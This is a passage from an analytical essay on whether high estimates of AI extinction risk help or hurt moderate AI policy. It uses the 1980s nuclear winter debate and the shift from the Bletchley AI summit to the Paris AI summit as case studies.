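That may be true, but talk of extinction can't have crowded out the hacking story if the hacks had already attracted little notice before Coxon resigned. Narayanan and Kapoor give other reasons for the lack of interest: hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. They also note that in Gallup polls only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem. With so little public attention on AI, a dramatic warning could draw new people to the subject as well as distract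 from other parts of it.

Pandemic warnings show the limits of a measured tone. In 2019, a report from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Governments did not prepare. At least 11 expert panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and most of those recommendations were not carried out. These warnings were credible, specific and cheap to act on, so toning down estimates of AI doom would not by itself get moderate proposals adopted.

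The case against p(doom) in the Breakthrough Journal comes from two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising environmental predictions of catastrophe. They claim no expertise in AI. They argue that extinction is the wrong standard, citing a 2025 RAND Corporation study of ways AI might wipe out humanity. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a cause of extinction because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although it could kill hundreds of millions or even billions. People who debate only extinction could therefore neglect dangers that any sensible government would want to prevent.

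This is a good argument for paying attention to catastrophes short of extinction, but a weaker argument that high estimates damage moderate proposals, because audits and incident reporting could help prevent both extinction and lesser catastrophes. The Breakthrough writers also say that fear of extinction has diverted time and attention from people's misuse of AI, but that doesn't seem true of published research, at least up to 2023. Kasirzadeh and a colleague examined 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce risks.

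Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* takes the researchers' fears seriously but objects to their percentages as guesswork that only seems mathematical. It warns that a debate between people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who call the warnings marketing will lead to terrible policy. Like Khlaaf's objection, its objection to percentages applies to low estimates as well as high ones, but a speaker could meet it by keeping the warning and dropping the figure.

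### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar case for years. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic, citing the fear of Iraqi weapons that helped to justify the 2003 invasion. He expected engineers to make AI safe the way they do other technologies, by testing and improving it step by step. In a November 2026 essay, he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

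In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) mainly argues against Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. Pinker says Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. He remarks that this is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

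The higher figure comes from a post in which Alexander explained why he was *less* of a "doomer" than some others. Pinker uses it as a prime example of doom. If contrast had worked on him, an estimate of one in three should have looked fairly moderate beside Yudkowsky's near certainty. The case shows how easily contrast can fail, though we can't infer how the public reacts from one critic, especially one who had already rejected the whole idea.

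Earlier in the autumn, Alexander had challenged Pinker to a debate, and Pinker had declined in an open letter. One of his arguments was that people who fear superintelligence wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing. In his reply, Alexander says he needs only the common-sense claim that each generation of AI models is more intelligent than the last, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He notes that in 2022 and 2023 Pinker doubted that models would get much better at tasks they then failed, such as simple arithmetic and reasoning about time. Later models did those tasks easily.

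This reply addresses whether the danger is real, not whether warnings are counterproductive, but the two questions are connected. People judge a warning by how far it is from what they already believe, and their beliefs change as they see what AI can do. A prediction that seemed ridiculous in 2022 may damage a speaker's credibility much less in 2026, and a correct one may improve it.

Critics can be right that a warning puts people off but wrong about the danger. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. As the paper's title suggests, a risk can deserve attention even at a low probability if the possible harm is big enough. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. That would justify a great deal of auditing, without anyone having to believe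 that the probability is 95%. For the same reason, the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to classing some risks as "speculative" and then giving them low priority.

None of this shows that 95% is correct. But if Soares believes that everyone will probably die, giving a lower figure just for its effect would mislead the people he is trying to warn, and they would lose trust in him if they found out. He has more freedom to choose what to say first. A doctor who thinks a patient will probably die without an operation shouldn't invent better odds, but she can explain the operation before she gives the odds.

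## Did the claims about nuclear winter help or harm arms control?

In 1983, a group of American scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could block out the sun, and some of them added that humanity might not survive. Other people were campaigning at the time for limited steps such as a freeze on nuclear arsenals, which makes this one of the closest historical parallels to the debate about AI doom. The warning had little visible effect on American arms control in either direction. It may have strengthened Mikhail Gorbachev's desire for disarmament, but apparently by persuading him rather than through a flank effect.

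### Smoke, darkness and cold

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear Winter* in *Science*. Building on work by Paul Crutzen and John Birks, they argued that nuclear explosions would set cities on fire and fill the air with soot. Within one to two weeks, the soot would encircle the earth and absorb sunlight high above the ground, leaving the surface dark and cold. In many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT), daylight could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C.

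Sagan, an astronomer famous for the television series *Cosmos*, described five of the scenarios in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*.

| Scenario | Total yield (megatons) | Share of yield on urban or industrial targets | Explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: military targets and cities | 5,000 | 20% | 10,400 |
| Military targets only | 3,000 | 0% | 2,250 |
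| Cities only | 100 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Military targets only, pessimistic assumptions | 5,000 | 0% | 700 |
| Military targets and cities, pessimistic assumptions | 10,000 | 15% | 16,160 |

The most surprising scenario, which targeted only cities, used less than 1% of the explosive power in the world's strategic arsenals, yet smoke from 100 burning city centres reduced daylight to a few percent of normal, as in the baseline war.

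The amount of smoke from a burning city comes from a simple multiplication:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes smoke

With the figures that Sagan gives for the baseline war, this comes to

- Inner cities: 12,000 km² × 100,000 tonnes per km² × 1.1% ≈ 13 million tonnes
- Suburbs: 230,000 km² × 15,000 tonnes per km² × 3.6% ≈ 124 million tonnes

Sagan thought that severe climate effects would begin at about 100 million tonnes of smoke, and the total of 137 million is well above that. But if only half as much of the suburban fuel became smoke, the total would fall below that level, to 75 million tonnes. The forecast therefore depended heavily on quantities that scientists could only estimate.

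The climate model was also crude. It tracked the air in only one dimension, up and down, and left out winds that carry smoke sideways and oceans that keep nearby land warm. Sagan acknowledged this, citing preliminary estimates that a fuller model would reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40 °C to 30 °C. He thought the result would still be catastrophic.

### Extinction and deep cuts

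The same issue of *Science* carried a companion paper by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 colleagues, including Sagan, on what the cold, darkness and radiation would do to living things. They thought there might eventually be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere, and that "the possibility of the extinction of Homo sapiens cannot be excluded". They gave no probability, so their warning was closer in that respect to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement than to a p(doom) of 95%.

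Sagan argued that if a certain number of nuclear explosions would ruin the climate, the world would be safe from that outcome only when it had fewer warheads than that. He put this threshold very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic ones between them. Getting down to that range would have meant a cut of 89% to 97%. Sagan called for a cut of more than 90%, which he thought would leave enough weapons for deterrence. He also argued that a large first strike would amount to national suicide even if the other side never fired back, because the cold would reach the attacker within days.

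This was a radical demand for the time, though not a call for abolition. Sagan did not reject the milder proposals then being discussed in Washington. He thought a freeze would stop arsenals from growing and would probably lead to annual reductions. A second plan, "Build-Down", required each side to retire more warheads than it added. At the rate its supporters proposed, arsenals would not have fallen below the threshold until around 2020, which Sagan thought too slow.

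### Publicity before peer review

The public heard about nuclear winter almost two months before scientists could read the paper on it. On 30 October 1983, Sagan's *The Nuclear Winter* (1983) explained the idea to readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine. A conference in Washington began the next day, and *Science* published the paper on 23 December. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical magazine article, pointed out this sequence. According to Knoblauch (2014), a historian reviewing research on the episode, Sagan also worked with a public relations firm and warned tens of millions of ABC viewers after the network showed *The Day After*, its film about nuclear war.

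In Sagan's defence, almost 100 scientists had examined the findings at a closed meeting that April. But some supporters of arms control were unhappy too. George Rathjens, an arms control expert at MIT, argued that Sagan's group had published too soon.

The scientific criticism grew as better models appeared. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model produced much milder cooling, nicknamed "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider saw no real prospect of human extinction and no plausible threshold for triggering a nuclear winter. Sagan's policy argument had relied most on those two ideas. They still expected serious climate effects, including a danger of famine in countries far from the fighting.

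In 1986, Russell Seitz, then at Harvard, attacked nuclear winter in *The National Interest* as politics presented as science. Sagan had opened his *Foreign Affairs* essay by saying that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than others. Seitz was still quoting that sentence against him in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016).

In January 1991, as war began in the Persian Gulf, Sagan warned on television that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened and cooled the area around the Gulf, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests survived. Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

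The error hurt Sagan's reputation but didn't stop arms control. In July 1991, while many of the wells were still burning, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which required much deeper cuts in strategic weapons than any earlier treaty. This is only one case, but it suggests that a moderate policy can survive an embarrassing mistake by a famous supporter if governments have other reasons to want the policy.

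### How the Pentagon answered

Officials took nuclear winter more seriously than their public statements suggested. *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr, 2024) presents declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. One is a study from August 1983 by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The laboratory's scientists found that smoke from a war with about 6,300 warheads could block at least 90% of the sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere and cool continental land by up to 30 °C. They said their results were in "qualitative accord" with those of Sagan's group.

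The physicist Edward Teller, a strong supporter of missile defence, wanted to refute nuclear winter but conceded that nobody had ruled it out. A National Research Council report in December 1984 avoided precise predictions but called severe effects a "clear possibility".

Congress responded with a defence law that required the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, to assess the science and explain what it meant for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), Weinberger accepted that a major war might cool the Northern Hemisphere but said nobody could predict by how much. As an example, he cited a new analysis of fires outside cities that found 30 to 300 times less smoke than Sagan's group had assumed.

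Weinberger concluded that American policy remained sound. He argued that if nuclear war was even worse than people had thought, preventing it mattered more, and that this required a strong deterrent and a defence against missiles. The Defense Department claimed that its arms build-up would help prevent nuclear winter, according to Penguin Random House's summary of Lawrence Badash's 2009 history, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*.

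Sagan had already answered the point about missile defence. A defence that stopped 95% of 10,000 warheads would still let 500 through, the lower end of his threshold for nuclear winter. But this reply works only if there is a threshold, a claim that Thompson and Schneider rejected.

Jeremiah Gertler of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Pentagon, thought nuclear winter had serious implications for strategy even if scientists couldn't prove it. His suggestions included keeping warheads away from cities and forests and switching to smaller, more accurate weapons. Sagan had worried about such weapons, because a country that could attack without ruining the climate might be more willing to strike first. According to *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, a 1991 article in *World Politics*, hawks used nuclear winter to argue for new weapons and missile defence, while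 doves used it to argue for disarmament.

*Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023) concludes from declassified documents that some Pentagon and NATO officials publicly played down the nuclear winter findings because they saw how much the findings could affect nuclear policy. It found no evident effect on plans for using nuclear weapons. Badash also concluded that nuclear winter was plausible but did little to shape policy. *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (Rubinson, 2014) disagrees with historians who dismiss nuclear winter as a political movement, and argues that it influenced the American debate. These views are compatible, since nuclear winter could have influenced the debate without doing much to change policy.

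### Did limited measures gain or lose support?

Support for milder proposals did not clearly rise after the autumn of 1983, as it should have under a positive flank effect, or clearly fall, as it should have under a negative one.

The best-known moderate proposal was a freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, before the public had heard of nuclear winter. The Senate rejected a freeze by 58 votes to 40 at the end of October, just as Sagan was announcing his findings. Congress never adopted one, and the campaign faded after Ronald Reagan won re-election in 1984. This is only weak evidence against a positive flank effect, because about 70% or more of Americans had already supported a freeze in earlier polls, which left little room for support to grow, and Reagan's victory had much to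 do with the economy.

There is equally little sign that the claims harmed arms control. The administration had opposed a freeze for years, so it didn't need nuclear winter as a reason. When its officials discussed nuclear winter, they mostly used it to support their own policies or stressed the uncertainties. Weinberger's report called even the one-dimensional model "a valuable research tool", though officials could have pointed to Sagan to ridicule everyone who wanted arms control.

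Limits on nuclear tests had a separate history. The Soviet Union stopped testing for about 18 months from August 1985, and in 1986 the House voted to suspend most American tests, though the measure never became law. A test ban would not have removed any of the warheads that worried Sagan, and its supporters had other arguments for it, such as that it would slow the development of new weapons.

The claims about nuclear winter had their clearest success in Congress when it demanded Weinberger's report. This requirement resembles the transparency duties some people now propose for AI companies, and it shows how an agency can satisfy such a duty while disclosing little. Senator William Cohen, who had sponsored the requirement, thought the report's 17 pages couldn't contain the evaluation he had asked for, and the White House science adviser called it "mostly mush". Congress asked for a second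 report, which also disappointed key senators. An interagency committee had considered spending $50 million on research over five years, but agencies reduced this to a few million dollars.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and the INF Treaty

Reagan found nuclear winter believable. In February 1984, he told Neil Kinnock, the leader of Britain's Labour Party, that it was "theoretically possible". At a press conference a year later, he recalled that a single volcano had cooled the earth and caused famines in the 1810s, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do.

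Reagan formed his main views on nuclear war before the theory of nuclear winter appeared. He said in April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and he announced his missile defence programme in March 1983. The theory may have confirmed what he believed, but it's hard to find a decision he made because of it.

The evidence that claims about nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev is stronger. In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, he said that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who worked with Soviet scientists on arms control, told the documentary series Retro Report that Gorbachev had said nuclear winter increased his concern about the arms race. But politicians' memories of their own motives are unreliable, and protecting life on earth is a more flattering reason to disarm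 than saving money.

In December 1984, American intelligence analysts thought that Soviet research on nuclear winter was largely derivative, that Soviet leaders used it as propaganda, and that it wouldn't change Soviet weapons policy. Their assessment is weak evidence against Gorbachev's own account, since he came to power three months later.

Nuclear winter also caused trouble for the Soviet government at home. The government had welcomed the argument against American weapons but did not want it applied to Soviet ones. According to Knoblauch's review of Rubinson's article, the dissident Vladimir Brodsky and his Moscow Trust Group held demonstrations to tell citizens about nuclear winter, and the state tried Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism".

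In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles. There are three reasons to doubt that nuclear winter deserves much credit:

- Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, two years before anyone announced the theory. The Soviet Union rejected the offer, and walked out of the talks weeks after Sagan's announcement because NATO was deploying new missiles in Europe.
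- Several other things changed before 1987. The Soviet economy was struggling, the Chernobyl accident had shown how far radiation can spread, and Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also restrict American missile defence.
- The treaty did little to prevent a nuclear winter. It eliminated 2,692 missiles but let both sides keep the nuclear material from the warheads, and tens of thousands of other weapons remained.

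Rubinson lists nuclear winter as one of many causes of the Cold War's end, alongside human rights and *glasnost*, Gorbachev's policy of openness. That seems about right. If nuclear winter did influence Gorbachev, a frightening claim helped arms control by convincing someone with the power to act.

A modern experiment suggests that such claims can persuade people. In January 2023, Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States about how the West should respond to a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. He showed half of them graphics about nuclear winter first. Support for nuclear retaliation was lower in that half, by 13% in Britain and 16% in the United States. Ingram measured opinions about using nuclear weapons, so we can't tell from this result whether the graphics would have increased support for a freeze.

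### The science since 1986

Later research did not settle the matter in Seitz's favour. In a 1990 update in *Science*, Sagan's group concluded that the basic physics had held up, though the amount of smoke was still uncertain. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot. In the simulation, the global average temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C and was still about 4 °C below normal after ten years. Sunlight heated the soot and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, so the cold lasted much longer than the original studies had suggested.

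Malhotra and Jaworek cite estimates from 2022 that a regional nuclear war could affect more than two billion people and a war between the United States and Russia up to five billion, mostly outside the countries at war. The main danger in this research is hunger rather than extinction.

Scientists still disagree about the terms in the smoke calculation above, as they did in 1985. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled fires after a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel in the cities.

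Congress asked for an independent assessment in its 2021 defence bill, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The report follows events from the choice of targets through fires and smoke to the effects on climate, food and society. It identifies large gaps in knowledge, including how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and recommends further research. More than forty years after the original paper, scientists agree on the mechanism but not on how large the effect would be.

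### How good a precedent is it for AI?

In both the nuclear winter and AI debates, respected scientists warned the public early about a catastrophe that nobody can safely test, and could not rule out extinction. In both, people can also accept the warning but draw the opposite conclusion from it. Weinberger used nuclear winter to defend the arms build-up, and someone who believes that AI could be extremely dangerous may conclude that their own country should build it first.

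The biggest difference between the nuclear winter estimates and p(doom) is that other people could rerun the nuclear winter calculations with their own assumptions, as Livermore did within months. Critics could dispute a specific term, such as the share of fuel that becomes smoke, and the estimates changed in response. A p(doom) has no such terms that everyone accepts. FRI's forecasters spent months discussing each other's estimates of AI risk, but the estimates barely moved closer together.

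The claim about extinction was more like a p(doom) estimate than the rest of the nuclear winter research was. Sagan's model calculated temperatures, while the statement that nobody could exclude human extinction was the judgement of a group of biologists. That statement was also among the first claims to lose support. The model also assumed that a nuclear war had already started and did not estimate its probability. Most p(doom) estimates include the chance that someone builds dangerous AI, and they would be easier to check if forecasters stated that chance separately.

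Before 1983, nearly everyone already agreed that a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, so nuclear winter made a known horror worse. People still disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all, and many expect large benefits from it. Extreme estimates could therefore change more opinions than Sagan's warnings could, in either direction, and the weak effects in the 1980s don't guarantee weak effects now.

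Arms control also had strong arguments that didn't depend on the climate. After Thompson and Schneider cast doubt on extinction, a treaty to remove missiles from Europe made as much sense as before. The same would be true of AI audits if their supporters mainly cited dangers that people can already observe, such as models breaking into other organisations' computers. Supporters who rely on a 95% chance of extinction could lose most of their argument to one better forecast, as Sagan could with his threshold.

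## Did extinction warnings cause the turn from the Bletchley summit to the Paris summit?

Extinction warnings probably did more to bring about the first AI summit than to cause the later turn away from safety. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union warned that AI could do catastrophic harm. Fifteen months later, in Paris, a larger group of governments signed a statement about access, innovation and sustainability that didn't mention catastrophe. Some critics say the 2023 warnings backfired, which would make the turn a negative radical flank effect. But the French hosts had their own reasons for changing the focus, and the American officials who attacked "safety" in Paris objected to almost every kind of AI regulation.

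### How extinction reached the British agenda

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) quotes one of the letter's questions: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction at the end of May.

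In a white paper published a week after the pause letter, the British government promised a "pro-innovation approach" and gave existential risk little space. In late May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting listed existential threats among the topics. All three executives signed the extinction statement a few days later. On 7 June, Sunak announced a summit on AI safety.

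Sunak also said publicly that the statement mattered to him. In a speech a week before the summit, he quoted it in full when explaining why governments should take the loss of control over AI seriously, though he added that people didn't need to lose sleep over it. In the same speech he announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models. There is rarely such direct evidence that an extinction warning led a head of government towards a moderate measure.

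The extinction warnings best explain why Sunak chose safety as the subject of the Bletchley summit. ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and Sunak wanted Britain to lead in a new field after leaving the European Union. Both helped bring about the summit, but they would have been equally good reasons to hold one on growth.

The statement Sunak quoted included no probability and no call for a halt. Yudkowsky's call to shut everything down, published in *Time* two months earlier, may have made the statement look moderate by contrast, but there is no sign that Sunak compared the two. Sunak's example is therefore evidence that extinction warnings can help moderate proposals, but it provides little evidence about how a p(doom) estimate of 95% affects them.

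### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They didn't use the word "extinction", and they listed bias, privacy and fairness as important issues too. They proposed moderate remedies: safety tests, better ways to evaluate models, and more transparency from companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that on the summit's second day, ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral agreed to work together on testing.

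The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, covered more than safety. The hosts had already dropped "safety" from the title, and the leaders' declaration put innovation and inclusion beside it. MacCarthy therefore overstates the summit's focus in writing that it continued the emphasis on safety and excluded almost everything else. Still, Seoul produced the strongest safety commitments of any summit. Sixteen companies promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Moderate proposals were still gaining ground a year after the extinction statement, so if there was a backlash, it was slow.

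The change came in Paris, where governments set out six priorities in the final text, including access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' commitments, but the only specific risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity".

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
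|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Agenda | Risks of the most advanced models | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, governance | People, planet and progress |
| Severe risks in the text | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Weapons and systems that evade human oversight | None | A general call for secure and trustworthy AI |
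| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK | More than 80 countries, including the US and UK |
| Main commitments | Government testing of models; an international scientific report | Safety frameworks from 16 companies | A platform for public-interest AI; monitoring of AI's energy use | Voluntary sharing of tools, skills and research |

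Of the 28 countries that joined the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, 22 are also on Canada's list of 60 signatories to the Paris statement. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64, so the overlap may be slightly larger. Most of the Bletchley governments therefore signed both the British text, which warned of catastrophe, and the French text, which did not. They may not have changed their minds, so much of the turn depends on what the hosts wanted.

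The turn lasted for at least another year. The United States and Britain both signed the New Delhi declaration, but it focused on access and development. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

### The claim that the warnings backfired

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the claim most clearly in Techdirt's *2024* (2024), shortly before the Paris summit. She wrote that AI panic had "reached the point of practicality and began to backfire". In her account, "doomers" scare people, the fear builds support for strict regulation, and the politicians who listen come to regret it. Her examples of scaremongers include Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who had put the probability of doom at 80%.

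Weiss-Blatt accepts that the warnings also caused the movement's rise. She writes that it went from the fringe to the mainstream in 2023 and influenced both Congress and the EU.

Weiss-Blatt's evidence of regret comes mainly from the EU's AI Act and a vetoed Californian bill, not from the summits. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the AI Act, said that Europe may have set the regulatory bar too high. But the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and many of its rules cover ordinary uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. Weiss-Blatt credits Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute with getting general-purpose models added, so extinction warnings may be responsible for that part. Mazzini's regret is about the breadth of the whole law, so it isn't evidence that extinction warnings discredited the law.

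MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the Paris summit as a chance to sideline existential risk. He thinks policymakers in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse what he calls science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them, so they talked vaguely about "AI safety". He doesn't quote any policymaker who said this. He also wants governments to keep testing models for real dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If he is right, Paris could have helped these moderate measures by separating them from warnings about extinction.

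Other critics think the warnings failed because people in power believed them. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that predictions of all-powerful AI inspired the founders of OpenAI to build it. He expected the same predictions to persuade the American government to develop AI for its military rather than slow it down. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly blames such predictions for convincing the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

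This resembles Weinberger's use of nuclear winter to defend the arms build-up, and some evidence supports it. In November 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI, although its main concern was China. The theory fits the Paris summit less well. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that AI "will never replace human beings" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025), which someone who had accepted the case for imminent superintelligence would be unlikely to say.

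### The French hosts' own plans

France offered to host a summit after Bletchley, and its organisers gave it a new purpose well before Donald Trump won the American election or the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, was already calling for "concrete action" in July 2024 (Axios, *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert*, 2024), more than three months before the election and almost six months before R1's release.

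Macron's government had strong economic reasons to shift the summit's focus away from safety. France is home to Mistral, one of Europe's few serious competitors to the American AI labs. In November 2023, within weeks of signing the Bletchley Declaration, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the EU should let developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves, while Mistral lobbied for softer rules. In March 2024, a national commission that Bouverot co-chaired recommended large investments in AI. In a later interview, Context's *Act now to shield children from AI, says French envoy*, Bouverot cited the announcement of 200 billion euros of investment as an example of the summit's achievements.

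The French organisers reacted to the extinction warnings, at least in what they said. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article from the British think tank RUSI, reports that from the opening address onwards, speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction. The scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley was discussed in a back room.

Bouverot's explanation is probably the best evidence that disbelief in the warnings affected a decision. The Paris agenda left out the possibility of AI escaping human control. Before the summit, she said that Bletchley had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment" and that there was no evidence today of AI escaping human control.

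Even so, Bouverot was rejecting the danger itself rather than an excessive estimate of it, so she would presumably have given the same answer to someone who put the risk at 5%. She also kept safety as one of the summit's five themes and described the change as broadening the conversation. An organiser who wanted to attract investors would have made much of the same change even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

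### What Washington objected to

Vance began his Paris speech by saying he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His best-known line was that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). Taken alone, this line would look like a reaction to alarmism.

But Vance spent much more time on other targets. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR, for their cost to American companies. He also objected to what he saw as ideological bias in chatbots and to energy policies that leave too little power for data centres. He didn't mention extinction, according to the full transcript in lmmx (2025), *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, and near the end he said that safety concerns still had a place. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the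 Global AI Agenda*, which praises the speech, describes it as a rejection of precautionary regulation in general.

The new administration's earlier decisions support the same conclusion. In July 2024, Republicans promised in their platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, which is a moderate proposal. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

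One of Vance's arguments is connected to the warnings. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rules would protect the public or the company. He had made the same point as a senator in July 2024, when he complained about technology executives who describe AI's terrible dangers and urge Congress to regulate quickly. Executives who signed the extinction statement may therefore have made him more suspicious of regulation.

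If extinction warnings did cause the turn, the damage came from who gave them rather than from how extreme they were. Yudkowsky and Soares give much higher estimates of extinction risk than most AI executives do, but they have no AI company to protect from competitors. Moderate proposals would also have lost support if the executives had lobbied for audits without mentioning extinction.

### The refusals to sign

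The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. The final text did not mention extinction, so neither country could have been objecting to such language in it.

The American objections covered much more than extinction. RUSI cites a report in *The Times* that the United States insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentions reported American concerns about the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". If these reports are right, the administration wanted existential risk left out along with climate and multilateral institutions, which it disliked for reasons unrelated to extinction warnings.

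American pressure probably doesn't explain why the French left existential risk out. The final text covers AI's energy use and refers to several UN initiatives, so the hosts evidently didn't give in on those two subjects. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that on 7 February, four days before Vance spoke, officials were circulating a text for adoption. His speech can't have shaped that draft, though American diplomats may have influenced it in private. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, an account by the safety advocate TheZvi, blames both governments.

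In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain had not signed the Paris declaration because it didn't "sufficiently address harder questions around national security" and gave too little practical clarity on global governance. This stated reason is almost the opposite of impatience with warnings. A second RUSI article, *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, described the refusal as a possible sign that Britain would defend the legacy of Bletchley.

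Not everyone accepted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text that the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, hoped the refusal would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Downing Street denied following the US. Nobody in the British government attributed the refusal to excessive estimates of AI risk.

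### China, growth and lobbying

Competition with China can explain some of the American tone, but DeepSeek released R1 too late to cause the turn. The release came three weeks before the Paris summit, after France had set the agenda and Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order. It probably made arguments for speed more persuasive. PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot had already raised security concerns in the United States. But the United States and China were also rivals in 2023, when both signed the Bletchley Declaration.

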